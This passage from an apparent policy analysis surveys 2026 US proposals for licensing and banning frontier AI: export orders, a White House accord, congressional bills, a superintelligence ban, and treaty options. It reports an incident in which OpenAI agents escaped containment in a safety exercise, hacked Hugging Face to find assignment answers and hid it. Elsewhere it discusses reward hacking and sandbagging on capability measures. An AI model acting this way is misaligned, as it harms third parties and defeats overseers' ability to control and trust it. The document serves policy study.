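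Even if the department could control the models, it had to show that letting people use them was an export. Under its rules, a company exports technology by sending it abroad or by "releasing" it to a foreigner in the United States. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and companies have relied on that advice since. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubt the department has that power now.

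The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If this can reproduce much of the model's ability, giving access is a little like handing over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the rules already let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. This reading of the rules is reasonable, but it may underrate the practical problem, because Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models.

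Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor cited in the essay, suggests that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That might cover instructions for making a weapon, but not most of what people ask a model for, whereas Lutnick had restricted entire models.

The department's legal argument was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since access to weights probably counts as a release of technology, but they were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

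### The executive order's voluntary tests

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to cooperate voluntarily. It told officials to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which results would make a system a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. A May draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after the industry and David Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

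Officials had a detailed framework by August but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and that the developer's employees would have limited access to it during the review. If so, the framework covers some internal use, which an ordinary licence to release would not. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could draw on it.

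The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June export order turned this arrangement into de facto licensing without authority from Congress. Kessler's testimony supports this argument. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On 26 June another developer had released its new models only to trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI, whose model also went through government review, said such reviews were not sustainable.

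A developer can still legally refuse the tests, so the arrangement is licensing only to the extent that the threat of an export order is credible. That threat depends on a legal theory that a court might reject. It worked in June partly because Anthropic shut the models down before negotiating.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the government's Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines:

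- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies that miss a date face no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

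The military contractors' code of conduct is stricter on inspection, because auditors check firms against published standards. The AI companies will set their own minimum standards, and they can do so a month after hiring their auditors. Without a common standard, an auditor can still find a danger, but nobody will be able to compare results across companies.

The contractors' association can expel a member, and an expelled firm can lose government work. The AI accord has no such link to government contracts. The White House could add one without new legislation, since it already decides which models federal agencies buy. It has also considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

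Coverage is better than it was for contractors because there are few frontier developers and most of the leading American ones signed. The main gap is foreign developers.

### Three bills in Congress

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by early December 2026.

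| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| What triggers review | Plans to release an advanced model | Plans to use a model internally or release it | The developer's size, in the July version |
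| How the government can block a model | By withholding approval | By order of the commerce secretary | By using a power to stop dangerous models |

Only MONITOR is a full licensing system, because a developer would need approval for every release of an advanced model. If the regulator were slow or undecided, the model would stay off the market. Under SAFE, a model would have to meet government standards, but the commerce secretary would have to act to block its release. This difference matters most when an agency is understaffed, since MONITOR would delay releases and SAFE might let a dangerous model through.

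SAFE would cover more of a model's life cycle, because government evaluators would test the model before its developer used it internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, a power closer to a ban than to a licence. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas, which is closer to SAFE's approach, but his bill has outside organizations do the testing.

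FRONTIER is the least prescriptive, and even after revision it has no binding federal safety standards. The July version, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It classed developers as "large" if they had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and as "very large" if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Only very large developers needed an assessment by a verification organization.

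Under that version the government would license the verifiers, not the models. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would test whether a developer's safety measures were adequate. Measures would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. If a model that the verifier had passed later failed this test, the verifier would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers would therefore have an incentive to report problems, which the White House accord does not provide.

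The penalty for developers was weaker, at up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). A full year of penalties for one violation would total at most $365 million, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May.

The July version also let the regulator raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. The regulator could therefore exempt cheap, harmless models if they came to exceed the threshold. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover them.

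The bills would also take effect at different speeds. The July version of FRONTIER gave the regulator 180 days to write rules, and large developers a year to publish safety plans and hire auditors. Most of SAFE would start after 18 months, so if it became law in January 2027, most duties would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe these powers as a targeted authority for serious and immediate danger. During the first 18 months, the government could act much as it did in June, with clear authority from Congress but without most of the new testing system.

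### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By June 2026 it wanted mandatory testing instead. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order, proposes requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". A developer that disagreed could release the model anyway, as long as it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

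The blueprint would also require annual outside audits, whistleblower protection, reports of serious incidents, and security for unreleased weights. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized evaluation. Once the federal system was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology about the blueprint, argues that an evaluator cannot really act as a gate without the power to refuse. Publication and later lawsuits may be enough to discipline a company over most harms, but they cannot undo a catastrophe. The deadline also makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension if it runs late.

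OpenAI reasonably wants a deadline, because an underfunded agency could otherwise hold back useful models indefinitely. Khan also accepts the value of not having a single government censor. A limited extension would address much of the delay problem, but it would not help if CAISI finished on time, found a serious danger and could only publish a warning.

Khan's other main criticism is that Congress might remove working state rules years before the federal ones are ready. Congress could override state laws in a day, but there are no agreed ways yet to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI does say the federal framework should come first, so the danger is in how Congress carries out the plan. Even then, Congress can pass a framework long before anyone can apply it. It passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition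 of an incident that companies must report.

### Capture and scarce expertise

A licensing system can protect established companies from competitors. Khan describes audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it becomes able to compete. The size thresholds in the July version of FRONTIER would have spared small companies, but a company had to meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as a large developer. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would therefore have escaped a large developer's duties.

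Established companies could gain more lasting influence by helping to write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement together with developers, using data the developers supply. Khan points out that whoever designs the measure effectively decides what counts as dangerous. Some involvement is unavoidable because the companies have most of the expertise. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts check them and make the final decision itself.

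Expertise is also the main limit on CAISI. A House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects people to be harder to get than computers, since running tests is much cheaper than training models. CAISI would have to recruit from the companies it tests, and its staff could later return to them. People in AI policy already make similar moves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) advises California on its frontier AI law. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports.

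California's law requires less of officials than licensing would. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. The resulting information could support a licensing system later, but the law does not let the state stop a release in the meantime. Singer and colleagues say even this lighter system needs more capacity for outside assessment.

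Supporters of private verifiers see them as the solution to the government's shortage of staff. In comments reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes the idea, says a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Private firms can pay more than the government, but they would draw on the same small group of experts, and developers would normally choose and pay the firms. Khan thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might set up its own testing faster and keep it more independent. This argument is persuasive for the few largest models, but less so if regulators also have to examine every update and internal use.

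### Open-weight models

Licensing can reach an American open-weight developer before it publishes a model. The July version of FRONTIER counted releasing the weights as a substantial change in deployment that could require a new risk assessment. Once the weights are public, a regulator has little left to withdraw. Khan adds that incident reporting hardly works for these models, because the developer cannot see what people do with them on their own computers.

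An American regulator has little power over the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models. It could bar federal agencies from using these models, as OpenAI proposes for any model without an evaluation, or pressure American companies that host them. Neither step would stop someone from downloading a copy. The four House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open models already had the ability that worried him. If those models did, the June order mainly hurt Anthropic's customers. If Anthropic's models were months ahead, the order may have given defenders some time.

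American developers of open models have the opposite worry, that the government will ignore them. *Fortune* reports that some were unsure whether they could submit a model under the August framework. They feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have official approval. A voluntary test could therefore favor the largest companies even if nobody intended it to.

### Dependence on the licensees

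The June order is some evidence that the government can act against a leading developer. It restricted the company's models soon after their release, even though the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's technology. By comparison, the State Department renewed Blackwater's contract while the FBI was still investigating the killings in Nisour Square.

Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, and after fourteen days Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to organizations that protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic had promised to cooperate by then, so dependence on the model may not have been the only reason. Still, restoring access to these organizations first suggests that officials thought it was harmful to keep the model from defenders.

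Banning a model becomes more disruptive after release, as hospitals, banks and government offices build it into their work. A regulator can more easily refuse a model that nobody uses yet, especially if customers can keep the previous version. This is a reason to decide before release rather than rely on revoking permission later, provided the regulator has enough staff to test the model in time.

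## Capability bans on superintelligence and self-improving AI

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and stop work on less advanced systems until a new federal department had written rules for them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. It had not become law by early December.

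### What the bill forbids

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligence if it outperforms people in most areas of mental work. A system also counts if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline published by sponsors Sanders and Casar on 3 September, had set a lower bar. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some models arguably already match people across a broad range of mental work. The outline also didn't specify whether the comparison was with an average person or a leading expert.

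A second ban covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, as Del Schlangen explains in a critical article in Reason. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one listed trait, and would bar companies from using one internally.

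The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded 10²⁵. The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts vacant.

Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

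| System | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Illegal | Illegal |
| Any system with a listed precursor trait | Illegal | Illegal |
| Other systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | Development stops | Legal with a charter and federal approval |
| Other, smaller systems | Legal | Legal |

The bill therefore prohibits the most capable systems and requires licences for less capable ones. If officials read the list of traits literally, the prohibition would cover most frontier models. If they read it narrowly, the bill would work much like the MONITOR Act, but with an added ban on future systems.

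A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". They would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, work with allies and export controls.

### Does it bind the government?

A capability ban has to bind the state as well as companies. The sponsors' outline bars any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence, and Reason describes the clause on precursor traits as applying to any person. A government department is ordinarily considered an entity but may not legally be a person. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court presumed that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. Sanders and Casar do not mention the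 Pentagon or the intelligence agencies in their outline. Unless the Act expressly covers federal agencies, a court could read at least part of the ban as exempting them, which would reserve that work for the state.

The sponsors' aims suggest that they want a true capability ban. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and a secret Pentagon program would defeat the policy of preventing superintelligence worldwide. An exemption would also help the government less than it seems. The government has no frontier model of its own and would probably need help from a contractor, which is certainly a legal person and so covered by the ban.

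The sponsors compare their proposed prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons law is an awkward model for a capability ban because it forbids private citizens to make the weapons while the government keeps thousands of them. Congress came closer to a capability ban in its 1998 law on chemical weapons, which lets federal agencies hold such weapons only until they destroy them. A similar clause in the sponsors' bill would settle whether its ban covers the government.

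### Would it outlaw today's models?

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would ban models already in use. He cites the sponsors' own statement, made when they announced the bill, that today's models could get around restrictions to hack into computers and could "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits.

The wording on research gives the sponsors some room. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. A court could decide that a system doing a quarter of the work does not "automate" the process, though the system might still "greatly accelerate" it. According to Reason, the evaluator METR estimated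 in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research.

The objection is hard to answer on hacking and deception. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. The agents therefore displayed at least two of the traits.

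Because the bill bans possession, it would apply to developers and anyone else who had a prohibited system, including someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer whose own tests had revealed such a trait would have little defense.

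Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reports that he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs. The outline also has the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorized hacking or resisting shutdown. A developer might therefore be able to keep a model by removing the dangerous capability. But defenders use the same hacking skills to find and repair flaws, so removal could deprive them of a useful tool.

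Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. This broader argument is a reason to halt further development, but it does not explain why possessing an existing model should be a crime. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan describes it, treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. That would be a more workable rule, because the department could investigate a model that showed such a trait and ban it only if the danger proved serious.

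### Permanent or conditional

Some critics accept much of the bill but not a permanent ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, objects to the whole idea, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

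ITIF's argument is strong against the pause and the list of traits, which would affect useful systems now, but weaker against the ban on superintelligence alone, which would let developers keep improving systems below that level. Nobody knows how many of the medical gains require a system that outperforms people at most things, so it is unclear how much the public would lose under that ban.

An earlier proposal set a condition for lifting the ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A conditional ban gives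 up fewer benefits if the safety problem turns out to be solvable. But it gives companies a reason to press for an early declaration of consensus, and someone would have to decide when the scientists agreed.

Several employees of AI companies support the Sanders and Casar bill, even though it would stop their own work. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement to Cappelletti's news agency that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". These supporters are too few to indicate much about what most staff think.

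### Limits on self-improvement and growth

In November Casar began to argue for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that the bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

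The argument for stopping self-improvement first is that it could greatly speed up AI progress. GovAI explains that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automating this work could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better successors. Years of progress could take months or less. A law that forbade only superintelligence might then take effect too late, because regulators would have very little time to act between the last legal system and a superintelligent one.

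A ban on self-improvement would also leave customers' existing products alone and regulate a process inside a handful of companies. But it would be hard to decide how much automation to prohibit. Banning any AI help with AI research would outlaw ordinary coding assistants at AI companies, while banning only full automation would let companies automate nearly all the work, by which time most of the acceleration might already have happened. Congress could set a limit in between on the share of work that is automated, but Anthropic's reported share rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, and companies can count tasks differently.

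The SAFE AI Act would address the same danger by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Act would not need to define self-improvement, since a regulator could act on rapid progress whatever its cause. But the regulator would need a reliable measure of progress.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a third kind of limit. They reportedly want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

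| Proposal | What it limits | How the limit could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence and listed traits | Congress changes the law |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement | Casar's condition is better control of the situation |
| SAFE AI Act | The speed of capability growth | The government decides |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI exceeds people | Developers show adequate safeguards |

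The Altman and Brockman plan is closer to a series of licences than to a ban, because it assumes developers will eventually pass each limit. It would be full licensing only if a state could refuse permission. As an agreement between laboratories, it has the same weakness as any cartel, because a member that thinks it can pull ahead gains by leaving. Casar told Roll Call in September that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

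### Can text prediction measure capability?

Altman and Brockman need a number to mark each limit, and they suggested perplexity, an idea they credit to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that comes next. For a passage of *N* words with probabilities *p₁* to *p_N*, perplexity is (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*). If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing between four equally likely words.

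The measure takes little compute to calculate and does not require examiners to invent ever harder tasks. It also tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power, so a company can roughly predict a model's score before training it, and a regulator could set a limit in advance.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. His view deserves weight because he led the 2020 research that showed that text prediction improves predictably with scale.

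Two models with equal perplexity can differ greatly in capability if one has learned to use tools, check its work and keep working for days. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people, since language models overtook humans at predicting the next word several years ago, long before they could do a skilled person's job. A developer could game the measure by making a model worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its useful skills intact.

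Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning may be the most serious. In this kind of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it much more capable without improving its text prediction. A laboratory near its perplexity limit would therefore have a strong reason to spend its computing power on reinforcement learning. Rewarding results can also teach a model to cheat, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to an assignment. A limit on perplexity could therefore steer developers toward a riskier way of improving their models.

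A set of demanding tasks would measure capability more directly than perplexity does, but developers could hold back a model's performance on those too, and each set soon becomes too easy. Perplexity could still serve as one warning among several, but it is too weak to decide alone when a ban applies.

### A step-by-step comparison with 1856

The Declaration of Paris still allowed navies to raid commerce, while a ban on superintelligence would bind governments too. Such a ban is easier in one respect, because no state has to scrap a weapon it already relies on. But governments find it hard to value something that does not exist. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports.

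Unlike the ban on privateering, a capability ban would have to overcome an active industry. British privateering had been declining for about seventy years when Britain signed the Declaration, and few investors had much to lose. Banning the listed precursor traits would directly threaten AI developers' revenues, which are large and growing. A ban limited to superintelligence would mainly threaten the expectations behind the companies' share prices, so it should meet less resistance, though probably still a great deal.

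A country that refuses to join a ban on superintelligence could also gain far more than one that refused to give up privateering. The United States kept its right to commission privateers after 1856, but its captains would have had few foreign ports in which to sell their prizes. A country that alone built a superintelligence it could control might not need other countries' cooperation to benefit from it.

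That advantage depends on control. Suppose a government values a controlled superintelligence at *G*, puts the harm from losing control at *L*, and thinks the chance of keeping control is *p*. If nobody else is building one, going ahead is worthwhile only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the harm is nine times the gain, *p* must exceed 90 percent. But if the government expects a rival to build one anyway, holding back no longer avoids the harm, and the case for caution weakens. Supporters and opponents of a ban therefore disagree partly about *p* and partly about what rivals will do, and a treaty can change only what rivals will do.

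Breaches of a ban on superintelligence would be harder to detect than breaches of the 1856 ban on privateering. A privateer had to attack ships in public and bring them to a port, and the owners complained. A developer can train and use a model inside its own buildings, and the first sign of a breach might be the finished system. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better precedent for this problem. It binds states themselves but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program for years after joining.

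### What could bring in China

One of the main arguments against the bill is that China would carry on while America stopped. According to Cappelletti, Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Trump could do the same with President Xi Jinping. The 1987 Reagan-Gorbachev treaty eliminated a class of missiles and let each side's inspectors into the other's territory. Proposals for an AI treaty concentrate on chips and researchers because inspectors cannot count copies of a model as they could count missiles.

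One draft treaty comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article I of the draft, each state promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent anyone else from doing so in its territory. Because nobody knows which advance would produce superintelligence, states would also have to stop activities that bring it materially closer.

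*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes finding existing AI chips and monitoring them. It cites war, terrorism and extreme concentration of power among the risks that might justify slowing or stopping AI progress for decades. Monitoring could fail if researchers found ways to train dangerous models with much less hardware, because a hidden site might then have enough chips.

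*Research.* Because of that possibility, some drafts would also restrict research. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would have states punish forbidden research, set up a secure channel for people who make a forbidden discovery by accident, and perhaps let international inspectors interview researchers. Interviews could expose a large program that hundreds of people know about, but a small team could keep quiet. More fundamentally, inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, as Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). For example, a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for any other model.

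*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, seeks to preserve access to the benefits of safe AI as an incentive to join. It cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and affirms that peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all of them. Access would appeal most to countries with no leading developers, much as safe neutral trade appealed to small states in 1856. China has its own models and would want more than access. It also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons, an exception that a ban on superintelligence could not offer.

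The most valuable thing the United States could offer China is probably its own restraint, verified by inspections. China's best models are only months behind, but if AI research becomes largely automated, the leader could pull away. A verified halt would protect China from that. Washington could also allow China more chips if they stayed in monitored data centers, though China would keep the hardware if it later left the treaty.

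If Congress permanently banned superintelligence before talks with China began, America would already have made its main concession, and Chinese negotiators might see no reason to offer anything in return. William Marcy, the American secretary of state, avoided this in 1856 by refusing to give up privateers without something in return. A temporary pause would leave America more to bargain with, because it could end the pause if China refused to join, but America would still lose part of its lead if the talks dragged on.

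The draft treaty is harsher toward holdouts than the 1856 Declaration, whose signatories only closed their ports. Treaty members would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent development in countries outside it. Denying those countries chips would be comparable to closing ports, but sabotage or an attack on a data center could start the war the treaty was meant to avoid, particularly if the holdout had nuclear weapons.

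Governments can prepare for inspections before they have a treaty. A RAND paper that Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 473* advises the United States to learn where computing power is and to develop technology for verifying possible agreements, while keeping its other options open. Negotiators would need those tools early, because they can sensibly promise to stop an activity only if the other side can check that it has stopped.
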